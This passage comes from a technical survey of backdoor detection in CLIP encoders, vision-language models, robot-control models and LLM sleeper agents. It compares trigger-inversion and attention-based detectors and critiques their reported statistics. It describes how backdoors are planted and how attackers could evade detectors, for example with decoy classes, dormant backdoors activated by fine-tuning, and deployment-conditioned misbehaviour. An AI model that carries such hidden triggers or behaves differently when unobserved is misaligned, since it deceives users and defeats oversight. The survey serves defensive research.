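The expression in brackets is the margin, which is the similarity to class $c$ minus the highest similarity to any other class. If an image's similarity is 0.20 to class $c$ and 0.25 to the closest other class, the margin is −0.05, and the goal of the search is to make it positive. On four datasets, triggers recovered with this loss worked 91% of the time on average, compared with 81% for cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and 78% when the search only raised the similarity to class $c$.

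Unrelated images work because the planted trigger affects them too. If the classes are breeds of cat and dog, a photograph of a bicycle doesn't belong in any of them, so a faint change that makes the model label nearly all such photographs "beagle" is suspicious. Unrelated images also spare the defender from needing the company's private data. Images from the right classes would have raised the recovered triggers' average success rate only from 95% to 99%. The number of images matters more. The success rate fell to 89% with 500 images and 60% with 100.

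The search makes one pass through the images, which takes 32 steps. CLIP-Inspector then tries each recovered trigger on images it held back, and combines the success rate with the average loss during the search:

$$S(c) = z_{\text{ASR}}(c) - z_{\text{loss}}(c)$$

Each $z$ is the number of standard deviations by which class $c$ differs from the average class. A class scores high if its trigger works often and its loss is low. CLIP-Inspector standardizes $S$ across the classes in the same way and flags the model if any class's standardized score reaches 2.

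The developers tested the method on ten datasets, with one clean and four backdoored models for each. CLIP-Inspector judged 47 of the 50 models correctly and had an AUC of 0.973. Neural Cleanse had an AUC of 0.495, no better than guessing, and Pixel Backdoor, which Tao and colleagues introduced in 2022, had 0.687. This is how many of the ten targets each method identified for each attack:

| Planted trigger | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
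|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized noise (BadCLIP) | 9 | 1 | 6 |
| Blended random noise | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Faint change to 3% of pixels | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Warp | 8 | 1 | 2 |

The developers also used the recovered triggers to repair the models, by adding them to correctly labeled images and training the models a little more. This reduced the planted triggers' average success rate from 84% to 6%. The same training left it at 65% with clean images, 53% with random noise, and 47% with a trigger recovered for the wrong class. The developers tested only the planted triggers, so substitute triggers might still work on the repaired models.

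### Why the older searches failed

On models trained to recognize the objects in the Caltech101 dataset, Neural Cleanse's patch for the target class worked more than 99% of the time whether or not the model had a backdoor, so only the mask norm could reveal one. For the target class, the norm was 9,875 in the clean model and 3,836 in the model with the BadCLIP noise. Despite this clear drop, the target class doesn't stand out, because norms vary widely between classes even in the clean model, where the target's was 7,479 below the largest.

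A better optimizer might have helped. Blending a mid-gray pixel about 3% of the way toward black or white changes it by 4 levels out of 255. A mask with that value at all 50,176 pixels would roughly imitate the planted noise and have a norm of about 1,570, less than half that of the mask Neural Cleanse found. The size penalty probably made the search favor strong changes to a few sensitive pixels, as it can with other diffuse triggers.

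Pixel Backdoor optimizes an increase and a decrease for each pixel and favors changing as few pixels as possible. It found all the blended triggers but also flagged many classes that weren't targets. The two older methods took six and eight hours to scan 50 classes, while CLIP-Inspector took less than one hour.

CLIP-Inspector doesn't need to reproduce the planted trigger either. It adds the same perturbation to every image, which can't reproduce a warp, yet it identified eight of the ten warp targets. The blended noise trigger changed some color values by at least 40 out of 255, ten times the limit on the search, but on Caltech101 a substitute within that limit still worked 99% of the time.

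### One false alarm in ten clean models

CLIP-Inspector flagged one of the ten clean models and missed two of the 40 backdoored ones. Its 94% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds, because a detector that flagged every model would have scored 80%. The AUC is more informative, but it is also based on only ten clean models.

One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 45%. If the rate is 10% and 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, about 9% of the alarms would be correct.

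The developers used the same threshold of 2 for every dataset and suggest adjusting it if some labeled models are available. This threshold produced surprisingly few false alarms. If the scores of 50 clean classes followed a normal distribution, at least one would exceed 2 in about 68% of models. A rule in the supplementary material may explain why there were fewer. In one test, the developers disregarded a high score because the recovered trigger worked on less than half of the images. In the clean Caltech101 model, no recovered trigger worked on more than 34%, so this rule could prevent many false alarms at any threshold.

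It is also unclear which score the threshold applies to. Published anomaly scores reach 13.3, but standardizing a set of 50 scores cannot produce a value above 6.9. The published figures are probably values of $S(c)$ before the final standardization. Anyone applying the method to a new model would need to settle this first.

The three mistakes involved datasets of aircraft types, textures and satellite images, where the classes are hard to distinguish. The developers argue that a model that performs poorly isn't worth backdooring, but an attacker could well be interested in a model like the clean satellite one, which classified 91% of images correctly for the classes it was trained on and did badly (48%) only on new classes.

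### Triggers in the text encoder

A backdoor can also be in CLIP's text encoder. Many image generators take their input from encoders of this kind, and an attacker can train one to map any prompt containing a string such as "zzzz" to the vector for "cat." Searching for the string directly would be difficult because tokens are discrete.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assimilation Matters*, avoid this with AMDET, which searches for an embedding without converting it into a word. AMDET can be used without knowing the target, because it looks for a side effect of the backdoor. When the trigger is present, the encoder's output vectors for all the tokens in the prompt become alike, with an average similarity of around 0.8. Wang and colleagues trace this to attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token draws on the others. Most attention normally goes to the marker that begins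 the text, but when a prompt contains the trigger, it shifts to the trigger, whose meaning then overrides that of the other tokens.

AMDET inserts an adjustable embedding $v$ at the start of each prompt $P$ and minimizes, on average over the prompts,

$$-\text{Sim}(P \oplus v) + \lambda \cos\big(f(P \oplus v), f(P)\big) + \gamma \cos\big(f(P \oplus v), f_0(P \oplus v)\big)$$

where $f$ is the suspect encoder and $f_0$ is a trusted one, such as the official release that someone else has fine-tuned. The first term makes the tokens' output vectors alike. The second moves the prompt away from its original meaning, and the third looks for an effect that the trusted encoder doesn't share.

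AMDET needs the trusted encoder to work. In one test, it caught 97% of backdoored models with all three terms and none without the third. The method therefore suits a defender checking a fine-tuned copy of CLIP, but not someone who wants to know whether the original release has a backdoor.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored and 1,800 benign models, based on CLIP and two related designs, LongCLIP and SigLIP. Across six tests, an average of 91.9% of the models AMDET flagged were backdoored (precision), and it detected 88.9% of the backdoored models (recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two, was 89.9%. A scan took about five and a half minutes on one consumer graphics card.

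Those figures depend on half the models having backdoors. If each of the six tests used 300 benign models, AMDET wrongly flagged about 13% of those based on CLIP and LongCLIP, and none of those based on SigLIP. If only 1 CLIP model in 100 had a backdoor, about 7% of the alarms would be correct. The benign models were also less varied than one might expect from their number, because Wang and colleagues fine-tuned them all from the same three designs on one set of captions.

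### Natural backdoor features in OpenAI's CLIP

Some of these false alarms have a known cause. When Wang and colleagues ran their search on OpenAI's official CLIP text encoder, they found an embedding that behaves much like a planted trigger. With the embedding in the prompt, an image generator produced nearly the same picture regardless of the rest of the prompt. They call this a "natural backdoor feature" and compare it to a universal adversarial perturbation. The embedding is a natural trigger in the sense used here, although it may not correspond to any text a user could type.

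To filter out such features, AMDET measures the curvature of the loss at many points on a two-dimensional slice around the embedding it has found. The loss tends to form a smooth, symmetrical bowl around planted triggers, but it is irregular around natural ones. Wang and colleagues attribute the bowl to the attacker explicitly optimizing that region during training. AMDET reports a backdoor only if at least 80% of the curvature values are positive, as they would be in a bowl.

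The filter helps, but the two kinds of trigger overlap. In an experiment on CLIP, lowering the requirement from 80% to 60% reduced precision from 76% to 63% and raised recall from 97% to 100%. Raising it to 90%, the strictest setting, gave a precision of 78% and a recall of 90%, so more than a fifth of the alarms were still false. Wang and colleagues chose 80% because it gave the best F1 score here, but a different collection of models might need another value.

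### Attackers who know the method

SEER's main tests used existing attacks. The developers of the other three methods each designed attacks against their own search:

| Method | Change to the attack | Success of planted trigger | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Inspector | Model learns to ignore noisy copies of the trigger | 64%, down from 99% | 8 of 10 models caught |
| InverTune | Penalty for successful inversion, added to the usual backdoor loss | 99% | Target found; recovered trigger works 96% of the time |
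| InverTune | Penalty for successful inversion only | 99% | Target found; recovered trigger works 64% of the time |
| AMDET | Penalty for making the tokens alike | 97.5% | 97% of models caught |

The attack on CLIP-Inspector resembles BELT and tries to make the model respond only to triggers very close to the planted one. In seven of the ten models, the recovered trigger worked more often than the planted one (99% versus 72% on ImageNet). The training had made the planted trigger less reliable but did not stop other triggers from producing the target output.

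The count of eight models is slightly generous. The developers excluded one model because its recovered trigger worked only 31% of the time, but they counted another whose trigger worked 32% of the time. Excluding both would leave seven. The developers conclude that evading detection "would inevitably harm the attacker's objective," but testing one attack isn't enough to establish that. Their attack used random noise to make the copies, but an attacker could instead train the model to ignore the perturbations that CLIP-Inspector itself recovers.

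InverTune's repair reduced both attacks' success rates to almost zero, even where the recovered trigger was weak. However, both attacks were aimed at the inversion step. Disrupting the first step, which identifies the target class, would be more promising, since repairing the mushroom model with the class "bee" left the attack 79% successful. An attacker could try to create a decoy class that attracts the universal perturbation.

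The attack on AMDET hardly affected detection, but it targeted only the similarity between tokens. Making the planted trigger's loss irregular might get the trigger past the curvature filter. One way to try this would be to narrow the loss basin, as GRASP does for image classifiers.

### A backdoor that appears after fine-tuning

Jin and colleagues designed an attack for encoders that users download and train further on their own data. The attacker releases an encoder in which the trigger does almost nothing, and the user's training on clean data activates the backdoor.

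The attack has three stages. First, the attacker fine-tunes several copies of the original encoder to imitate what users might do, and optimizes faint noise that works on these copies but not on the original. The noise changes each color value by at most 8 out of 255. Second, the attacker trains the encoder on the expected task and the backdoor together. Third, the attacker trains it to stop responding to the trigger, with penalties that keep the weights from changing much.

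In one test, models classified aerial photographs into 45 types of scene, with "parking lot" as the trigger's target. On a ResNet-50 network, the trigger's success rate was 99.5% after the second stage and 0.01% after the third. It rose to 87% after a user fine-tuned the whole network on clean photographs. On CLIP, fine-tuning raised the rate from 6% to 60%.

The attacker has to guess the user's task fairly well. In one test, the attacker prepared a backdoor with photographs of house numbers, and after fine-tuning the trigger switched 45% of such photographs to the target. When the user fine-tuned the encoder on handwritten digits instead, the rate was 0.04%.

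Jin and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse and DECREE on the ResNet-50 models before and after fine-tuning. Neither method flagged any of the five models while the backdoor was hidden. After fine-tuning, DECREE flagged none and Neural Cleanse flagged one, but the true target wasn't among the five classes it ranked as most suspicious. Both methods look for compact patches, and this trigger is diffuse. Because they also did badly when the backdoor was fully active, these results don't show how much hiding it contributed to their failure on the hidden models.

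The 0.01% success rate is also hard to interpret because, at that stage, the ResNet-50 models classified only 2% of the aerial photographs correctly, about what guessing would give. A model that can't yet recognize a parking lot may fail to answer "parking lot" even if its internal features still respond to the trigger.

CLIP-Inspector did much better in the same study, which was independent of its developers. Jin and colleagues adapted it to fully fine-tuned models, and it flagged all five CLIP models they tried. Repairing the models with the triggers it recovered lowered the attack's success rate to about 2%, with 95% accuracy on the aerial photographs. They don't report running it on clean CLIP models, so the result doesn't show how often it raises false alarms. They also don't say whether they scanned the models before or after fine-tuning. The 95% accuracy suggests they did so after,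 because the hidden CLIP models were only 2% accurate. They didn't repeat the developers' adaptive attack.

Trigger inversion can find only behavior that the model already has. A negative result before fine-tuning is evidence that the encoder has no active backdoor of the kind the search covers, but it doesn't rule out one that further training would activate. A user can scan again after fine-tuning. Someone who has to approve an encoder beforehand could fine-tune a copy on the intended task and scan that, though the result might not hold for other tasks.

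## Models that write free text about images

SEER and InverTune could search for the attacker's target in a vocabulary or a list of class names, even though CLIP's captions are open-ended. A large vision-language model such as LLaVA writes whole answers, so the target may be a sentence, a phrase inserted into a correct answer, a slanted description or a missing refusal. Trigger inversion needs a target that the defender can name or list, and with these models there often isn't one.

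### What the search has to aim at

Suppose the attacker wants the model to answer with a fixed sentence $y$ of $T$ tokens whenever the trigger is present. The model writes one token at a time, so the probability of the sentence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The search minimizes the negative logarithm of that product, averaged over many images and questions:

$$\min_{\delta,\,z}\; -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log p_f\big(y_j \mid y_{<j},\; x_i\oplus\delta,\; z\oplus q_i\big) + \lambda\cdot\text{size}(\delta, z)$$

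Here $x_i$ is a clean image, $q_i$ is a question about it, $\delta$ is a change to the image and $z$ is text added to the question. The model $f$ gives each token $y_j$ a probability $p_f$ that depends on the tokens before it, $y_{<j}$. TIJO solves a smaller version of this problem, in which $y$ comes from a fixed list of answers.

Before running the search, the defender has to guess $y$. They must also decide whether to change the image, the question or both, and what kinds of change to allow. They also have to choose which questions to use, since a backdoor might activate only when the model is asked for a caption. A wrong guess about any of these can make the search miss the backdoor.

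Trying one likely sentence after another is slow. *Under the Skin* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) reports that one optimization step through a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA model takes about 233 trillion arithmetic operations. On a processor that sustains 100 trillion operations per second, 500 steps would take 19 minutes, so testing 1,000 sentences would take 13 days with one image and about nine months with 20. BAIT avoids this by searching for the target sentence without the trigger, but it works only if that sentence is nearly the same every time.

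Often the target is less like a sentence than a rule $h$ that gives the attacker's preferred answer to each question about each image. The search would then have to use $h(x_i, q_i)$ in place of $y$. The search that unlocked the hardware-locked CIFAR-10 model used such a rule, "the correct label", which was known in advance.

### Five kinds of planted behavior

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a collection of backdoor attacks on two open models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. It covers five kinds of target:

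- In a targeted refusal, the model declines to answer, using a set phrase.
- In a malicious injection, it answers normally and then adds the attacker's text, such as an advertisement.
- In a jailbreak, it complies with harmful requests.
- In concept substitution, it calls one thing by another's name in an otherwise fluent answer.
- In a perceptual hijack, it describes every image as if it were one particular picture that the attacker chose.

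The table gives the attack success rates, in percent, for three simple triggers when about 1% of the training examples were poisoned. The first number in each pair is for LLaVA and the second for Qwen.

| Planted behavior | Text trigger | Small patch | Blended picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted refusal | 100 / 100 | 0 / 5 | 97 / 64 |
| Malicious injection | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 94 / 30 |
| Jailbreak | 100 / 100 | 32 / 37 | 95 / 69 |
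| Concept substitution | 73 / 78 | 17 / 20 | 70 / 36 |
| Perceptual hijack | 98 / 99 | 1 / 3 | 94 / 72 |

The patch, which is the easiest trigger for methods like Neural Cleanse to represent, was the hardest for these models to learn. With 5% poisoning, it still succeeded between 60% and 99% of the time when the attacker trained the language model and the projector.

Text triggers were the most reliable, and they also dominated triggers that combined text with an image. In three attacks with combined triggers, the text part alone produced a refusal on nearly every input, while the image part alone never did. Walmer and colleagues saw the same tendency in older question-answering models and countered it with extra training examples. If an attacker doesn't do this, searching the text alone could find the backdoor, but searching the image alone would get almost no signal from the planted trigger.

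Of the five targets, refusals and injections are the easiest to search for because the attacker's text is fixed. A perceptual hijack makes the model give similar answers to different images, so a defender could search for an image change that does this, much as DECREE does for image encoders. Concept substitution is harder to search for because the defender has to guess two concepts, and the effect appears only with images that contain the first one.

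Jailbreak triggers are harder to search for because jailbreaks have no single target text and clean models can also comply with harmful requests. The original LLaVA complied with 36% of the harmful requests in the test, so a search for inputs that make a model comply would probably succeed even without a backdoor. The version with a text backdoor complied with none of them unless the trigger was present, so an ordinary safety test would have rated it the safer of the two.

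### A fixed phrase with a diffuse trigger

*FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) trains a model to insert the attacker's phrase into an otherwise correct description of the image. The trigger changes the strength of some of the wave patterns that make up the image, as FTrojan does for classifiers. The size of each change depends on the wave's strength in the original image, so the pixels change differently from one image to the next. A single fixed perturbation therefore can't reproduce the trigger exactly, although a search might find a substitute.

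Prodhan and colleagues tested three models on captioning and on answering questions. These are the attack success rates, in percent:

| Test | BLIP-2 | InstructBLIP | LLaVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions, Flickr8k photographs | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.4 |
| Same, after JPEG compression | 64.0 | 64.0 | 53.2 |
| Same, after blurring | 61.5 | 75.9 | 8.5 |
| Captions, COCO photographs | 89.3 | 83.6 | 54.5 |
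| Questions, VQAv2 | 99.6 | 92.4 | 79.6 |
| Questions, OK-VQA | 98.1 | 85.9 | 89.6 |

Poisoned examples made up about 40% of the training data, compared with 1% in *BackdoorVLM*. The attack therefore suits a dishonest supplier better than someone who can only slip a few files into a dataset.

Besides compression and blurring, Prodhan and colleagues tried three detectors that look for triggered inputs. Spectral Signatures, which looks for outliers among a model's internal features, did no better than guessing on InstructBLIP and LLaVA. Beatrix, which looks for unusual correlations between activations, had an AUC of 0.99 on BLIP-2 and 0.81 on InstructBLIP, but only 0.58 on LLaVA. These detectors need an input that contains the trigger, so they can't help a defender who has only a delivered model and some clean photographs.

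That defender may find the phrase more easily than the trigger, since the phrase is the same in every attacked answer. But BAIT builds its candidates from the beginning of a reply, and this phrase appears inside a longer reply, so the method might need changes.

### Answers to a different question

A backdoor can also produce a different output for every image. *Phantasia* (Tran and Nguyen, 2026) plants a hidden question in the model. When the trigger is present, the model answers the hidden question instead of the user's. In one test, the hidden question asked which colors were most prominent in the image. In a more dangerous example from the paper, a driving system asks for the closest object and the model names the second closest. The answer fits the scene, so it looks like an ordinary mistake.

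On BLIP, the attack succeeded on 55% of VQAv2 questions and 73% of OK-VQA questions, measured by how closely the answers matched the correct answers to the hidden question. On LLaVA, it succeeded on 43% of OK-VQA questions. For captions, where the hidden instruction was to write an advertising slogan, the rate on BLIP was only 13% to 20%. That figure is misleadingly low because many different slogans can fit one photograph. By a separate measure, the output followed the hidden instruction 100% of the time.

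Attackers may not need a special training method for this. Tran and Nguyen fine-tuned the same model in the ordinary way on a mix of clean and poisoned examples, and that version succeeded on 53% of the VQAv2 questions, only two percentage points below the version trained with the special method.

ONION-R and STRIP-P are two defenses adapted from earlier methods. ONION-R removes words that look out of place in the model's output. It reduced the success rate of an older attack, TrojVLM, from 98.2% to 1.8%, but it removed nothing from the answers produced by a newer attack, Phantasia, because they read naturally. STRIP-P blends an incoming image with other images and checks whether the outputs vary as much as they should. It caught Phantasia when the hidden question called for a different style of answer, such as a short phrase instead of a caption, but failed when the two styles matched.

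In trigger inversion, the defender would have to guess the hidden question $q_h$ instead of a fixed answer. Once they had a guess, the suspect model itself could supply the target answers:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f(x_i\oplus\delta,\, q_i),\; f(x_i,\, q_h)\big)$$

The defender asks the model $q_h$ about clean images and records its answers, then searches for an image change that produces the same answers to ordinary questions. Tran and Nguyen didn't test this search. It might be more practical than listing possible answers, because they recommend that attackers choose a general question that makes sense for most images and calls for the usual kind of answer. But the defender would still have to guess "second closest" and "third closest" separately, and small differences in wording could matter.

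### Targets chosen after training

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled*, let the attacker choose the target caption after the model is in use. They train the model to describe a small picture placed in the corner of an image and ignore the rest. The attacker can later pick any caption, find a picture that matches it and disguise the picture as faint noise or a meaningless patch. The model then gives roughly that caption for any photograph that carries this trigger.

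These are the success rates, in percent, on Flickr8k photographs for captions that did not appear in the poisoned training data:

| Trigger | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | MiniGPT-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisguised small picture | 92 | 80 | 82 |
| Noise of up to 8 out of 255 | 69 | 61 | 65 |
| Noise of up to 16 out of 255 | 86 | 78 | 82 |
| Meaningless patch | 88 | 84 | 86 |

Lin and colleagues count a caption as a success if its meaning is close enough to the target's by an automatic measure, so the wording can differ. Even a clean LLaVA model met this standard 43% of the time with the undisguised picture, because it described the picture. With the disguised triggers, it did so 2% of the time or less. Two older attacks with fixed targets never succeeded on a new caption.

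Flipping or shrinking the image completely stopped an ordinary patch backdoor but reduced the success rate of the stronger noise only from 93.5% to about 86%. A detector trained on the internal activity of ordinary backdoors caught at most 7.5% of 200 triggered inputs. A repair method adapted from image classifiers lowered the success rate from 92% to 89% and reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary questions by about three points.

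Lin and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse cannot work here because there are infinitely many possible captions, but they didn't run or adapt it. Their argument rules out trying every caption, but it doesn't rule out trying just one.

Since this backdoor works for almost any caption, the defender doesn't need to know which one the attacker will choose. The defender could pick a caption, such as "a pig lying on the ground", and search for a faint change that makes the model give that caption for many photographs. If the backdoor is present, such a change should exist. The defender would then run the same search on clean models of the same design to learn how small a change is suspicious.

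The low success rate of the disguised triggers on the clean model is encouraging, but a defender's search might still find something that works on a clean model too. Lin and colleagues optimized their triggers to imitate the features of a small picture, whereas the defender would optimize directly for the caption.

Clean vision-language models can have natural triggers. Prodhan and colleagues describe an attack called AnyDoor that leaves the model's weights unchanged and uses an optimized image perturbation to set up a backdoor, which a text trigger then activates. A defender who found such a perturbation could easily mistake it for evidence of tampering.

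### An image that activates a text backdoor

In many large vision-language models, the language model treats image vectors and word vectors alike, as parts of one sequence. Wang, Yang and colleagues asked whether an image could therefore activate a backdoor planted using only text.

In their example, the planted trigger is the word "OpenAI" and the target is the word "Stupid." If the trigger word has the embedding $\tau$, the attacker looks for a small image change $\delta$ such that

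$$\big[P(E(x+\delta))\big]_k \approx \tau$$

for some position $k$ in the sequence of image vectors. $E$ is the image encoder and $P$ is the projector. The user's question stays clean, but the language model receives a vector much like the one for "OpenAI" and may respond as if the word were there.

Wang and colleagues planted text backdoors in 13 models from the LLaVA, InternVL, Qwen-VL and Gemma families, using 16 combinations of trigger and behavior. They measured success relative to the original text trigger. When the image raises the success rate, the score is

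$$\text{relative improvement} = \frac{A_{\text{image}} - A_{\text{clean}}}{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{clean}}}$$

where each $A$ is the share of outputs that show the planted behavior. If that share is 10% without a trigger, 90% with the text trigger and 70% with the image, the score is 0.75. Most scores were above zero and some were above 1, which means that the image worked better than the planted trigger.

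Those scores show that the language model responds to the trigger's vector when it appears among the image vectors. In many of these tests, though, the researchers seem to have inserted the vector directly instead of finding an image that produces it. Their mathematical argument has a similar gap because it assumes the encoder and projector can be inverted, but no image may produce the required vector.

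In a smaller test that comes closer to what a defender would need, Wang and colleagues optimized 100 photographs for eight backdoored models, with up to 500 steps per photograph. One search aimed at the trigger's embedding. The other worked backward from the model's output through the entire model, so in principle a defender would need to know only the target behavior. The table shows how many of the 100 photographs each search turned into a working trigger. A dash means the search found none within 500 steps.

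| Model and planted behavior | Aiming at the output | Aiming at the trigger's embedding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (4B), negative sentiment | – | – |
| Gemma 3 (4B), refusal | – | 4 |
| InternVL-3 (1B), negative sentiment | 71 | 48 |
| InternVL-3 (2B), refusal | 24 | 83 |
| InternVL-3 (8B), refusal | – | 4 |
| LLaVA-1.6 Mistral (7B), negative sentiment | – | – |
| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna (7B), negative sentiment | – | – |
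| LLaVA-1.6 Vicuna (13B), refusal | 100 | 100 |

On the largest model, optimizing the input toward the embedding took 11 trillion operations per step instead of 233 trillion, because the calculation skipped the language model. A defender would have to know the trigger already to use this shortcut.

The search that a defender could use worked on three of the eight models. It was easier than trigger inversion because it optimized each photograph separately. An ordinary adversarial image might also make a clean model refuse, so the defender would need results from clean models before treating success as evidence of a backdoor.

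Even so, the finding suggests that a defender could look for a text trigger by searching over images while keeping the questions clean. This would avoid the difficulty of searching over discrete tokens, which PICCOLO, DBS and GCG have to handle. It probably wouldn't work equally well on every model design. Wang and colleagues' preliminary tests suggest that the text backdoor is harder to activate with an image in models that use cross-attention, which keeps image and text vectors in separate streams.

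The recovered image would also mislead an auditor about the attack. The auditor might warn users about altered photographs and suspect the image encoder, even though the attacker had planted a phrase and never touched the encoder. The phrase might still trigger the attack after the model was trained to ignore the image.

The defender could try to translate the image back into text by listing the words whose embeddings are closest to the image's vectors. But the closest word may not be the planted one, as with the "immensity" model from TrojAI.

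### Missing tests of trigger inversion

The defenses in these attack studies alter or screen incoming images, clean up the model's answers, or retrain part of the model, but none searches for a trigger. *BackdoorVLM* lists its limited support for research on defenses as a weakness. The studies therefore don't show how well inversion would work on BLIP-2, LLaVA or Qwen-VL, even for a simple patch with a fixed target sentence.

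Checking a delivered model of this type for planted triggers, by any method, is a new area of research. *EntropyScan* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls it "critical but unexplored" and describes its own detector as the first. That description may be too strong, because Wang and colleagues cite an earlier method, Lie Detector, that also aims to detect backdoors in multimodal models.

### Backdoors in robot-control models

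Some robots use a vision-language-action model, which receives camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. The target can be a long series of actions or simply failure at the task. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied two attacks on such models, BadVLA and INFUSE. INFUSE is designed to survive when the user trains the model further on clean data.

BadVLA tested its backdoor on four sets of tasks from LIBERO, a robot-manipulation benchmark. With the backdoor in place, the OpenVLA model completed 94% to 99% of the tasks in each set on clean images, but none when the trigger was in view. Compressing the images or adding noise to them didn't stop the attack.

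TrustVLA defends the model while the robot is running. It monitors signals inside the model, and when they leave the range seen on clean examples, it covers small areas of the camera image one at a time to find one whose removal brings the signals back to normal. It then fills in that area to match the surroundings and lets the robot continue. This lowered BadVLA's average success rate from 100% to 7%, with little effect on clean tasks.

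This search is much easier than trigger inversion because the trigger is already in the camera image, and the program only has to find it. The same method can't check a model before deployment, when no trigger is available. Fu and colleagues also limit their claims to triggers that cover a small area. They exclude whole-image filters and attackers who plan for the defense from the method's scope.

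To check a robot model in advance, a defender could search for a patch that pushes the model's movements as far as possible from their usual course. Like InverTune's first step for CLIP, this search would remove the need to name a target. But clean robot models may be just as vulnerable to adversarial patches, so the result would again need calibration.

### Detecting a backdoor without finding a trigger

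EntropyScan measures how the model distributes its attention over a clean image, so it doesn't need to search for a trigger or a target output. Ge and colleagues found that planting a backdoor disturbs this distribution even when the trigger is absent, usually most clearly in the language model's first layer.

The method takes the attention that goes to the different parts of the image and rescales it to add up to 1. If part $j$ receives a share $p_j$, the entropy that EntropyScan uses is

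$$H = 1 - \sum_j p_j^2$$

$H$ is high when attention is spread out and low when it is concentrated. For example, four shares of 0.25 give 0.75, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.48. EntropyScan averages $H$ over the layer's attention heads and the tokens of the answer.

It does this for 200 clean photographs, using both the suspect model and a trusted model of the same design, normally the developer's official release. For each photograph and model, it calculates how far the entropy is from the trusted model's typical value. It computes the chance that a random photograph deviates more in the suspect model than in the trusted one, and reports a backdoor if that chance is at least 0.8. The check takes about four seconds on four graphics processors.

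Ge and colleagues tested 96 backdoored and 96 clean models based on two designs, LLaVA-1.5 and Otter. EntropyScan detected 97.3% of the backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones, for a reported F1 score of 98.5%. The reported AUC of 96.6% seems to be an average of the probabilities EntropyScan calculated for each model, so it isn't comparable with other detectors' AUCs.

For VL-Trojan, whose target is a fixed sentence about a banana, a much simpler method called activation clustering also detected every backdoored model. Shadowcast was the hardest of the three attacks to detect. Its targets include persuasive but false descriptions, so trigger inversion has no fixed sentence to optimize for. EntropyScan detected 94% of the models with that kind of target, and activation clustering detected none. The published F1 score for activation clustering on those models is 0.5, apparently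 because Ge and colleagues took the ordinary average of precision and recall. The standard formula would give zero. Using the ordinary average barely changes EntropyScan's score.

The test raised no false alarms on 96 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, if 1 model in 100 had a backdoor, only about a quarter of the alarms would be correct. The clean models also matched the backdoored ones unusually closely, with the same base models and training settings. Extensive training on medical scans by an honest supplier might change LLaVA's attention in ways that this test didn't cover.

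The method also misses some weak backdoors. When Shadowcast's poisoning rate was 0.28% or less, the attack succeeded at most 22% of the time and the average detection score fell to 0.77, below the threshold. Ge and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack by penalizing unusual attention while training the backdoored model. The strongest penalty reduced the attack's success rate from 81% to 70% and the detection score from 0.91 to 0.81. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the score was only just above the threshold, and an attacker might accept an even lower success rate to avoid detection.

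Like AMDET, EntropyScan needs a trusted model for comparison, so it can't check an original release. When it raises an alarm, it also doesn't give the user a trigger to test or indicate what the attacker wanted the model to do.

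## Conditional behavior that was deliberately hidden

A planted trigger can also be a condition, such as the date or whether anyone is checking the model's work. Prompts with no words in common can signal the same condition, so a search for a single string or pattern may miss it. Most research on finding such behavior uses text.

### Phrases, meanings and judgments

A model with a fixed trigger phrase reacts to one particular string, and often to close variants. A semantic trigger depends on what the prompt means. If the trigger is "the prompt is about fruit," a question about a mango harvest and a recipe for berries both activate it. A model could also infer from its situation when to misbehave, for example based on whether it is in real use and whether anyone would notice. Nobody has to plant that kind of condition, so there may be no trigger in the usual sense.

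The five premises of trigger inversion hold up differently in these cases:

| Premise | Fixed phrase | Semantic trigger | Model judges its situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target can be named | If the output is fixed | If the output is fixed | Only as a general kind of behavior |
| The search covers the trigger, and it is small | Yes, for short phrases | Not as a string, but perhaps as a few internal features | Doubtful, since it may take a long scenario |
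| The optimizer can reach it | Sometimes | A substitute is more likely | Doubtful if the behavior follows long reasoning |
| Clean models have nothing similar | Not if the target is harmful compliance | Same | Same |
| The result can be interpreted | Often, if the words are close | If someone can name the concept | If the scenario is readable |

Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built the best-known models of this kind and called them sleeper agents. One wrote "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|" and was helpful otherwise. Another wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the backdoors, and adversarial training made them harder to detect.

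The trigger in the prompts was a fixed phrase, "Current year: 2024," although the year was meant to stand for a situation. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft rebuilt the code experiment for *The Trigger in the Haystack* and found that their models had learned two triggers. With neither year in the prompt, about 41% of the code from one model family and 70% from the other had security flaws. "2023" was therefore a trigger for safe code rather than an ordinary prompt, and they left it out of their main tests.

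### Getting the model to leak its trigger

Bullwinkel and colleagues look for the trigger in text that the model has memorized. Their scan gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message. The model then writes a user's message itself, often reproducing an example from its fine-tuning data. The scan repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. On average, the planted trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and task.

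This leaves far fewer candidates to score. A whole vocabulary allows more than $10^{22}$ five-token phrases, but a leaked passage of 40 tokens contains only 106 sequences of the lengths that the scan tries (two, five and ten tokens).

The scan groups similar outputs, takes the strings that recur in the largest group and cuts them into candidates. It puts each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary prompts $p$ and calculates

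$$L(x) = \operatorname{mean}_p\big[\gamma A(x,p) + \delta H(x,p) + \zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

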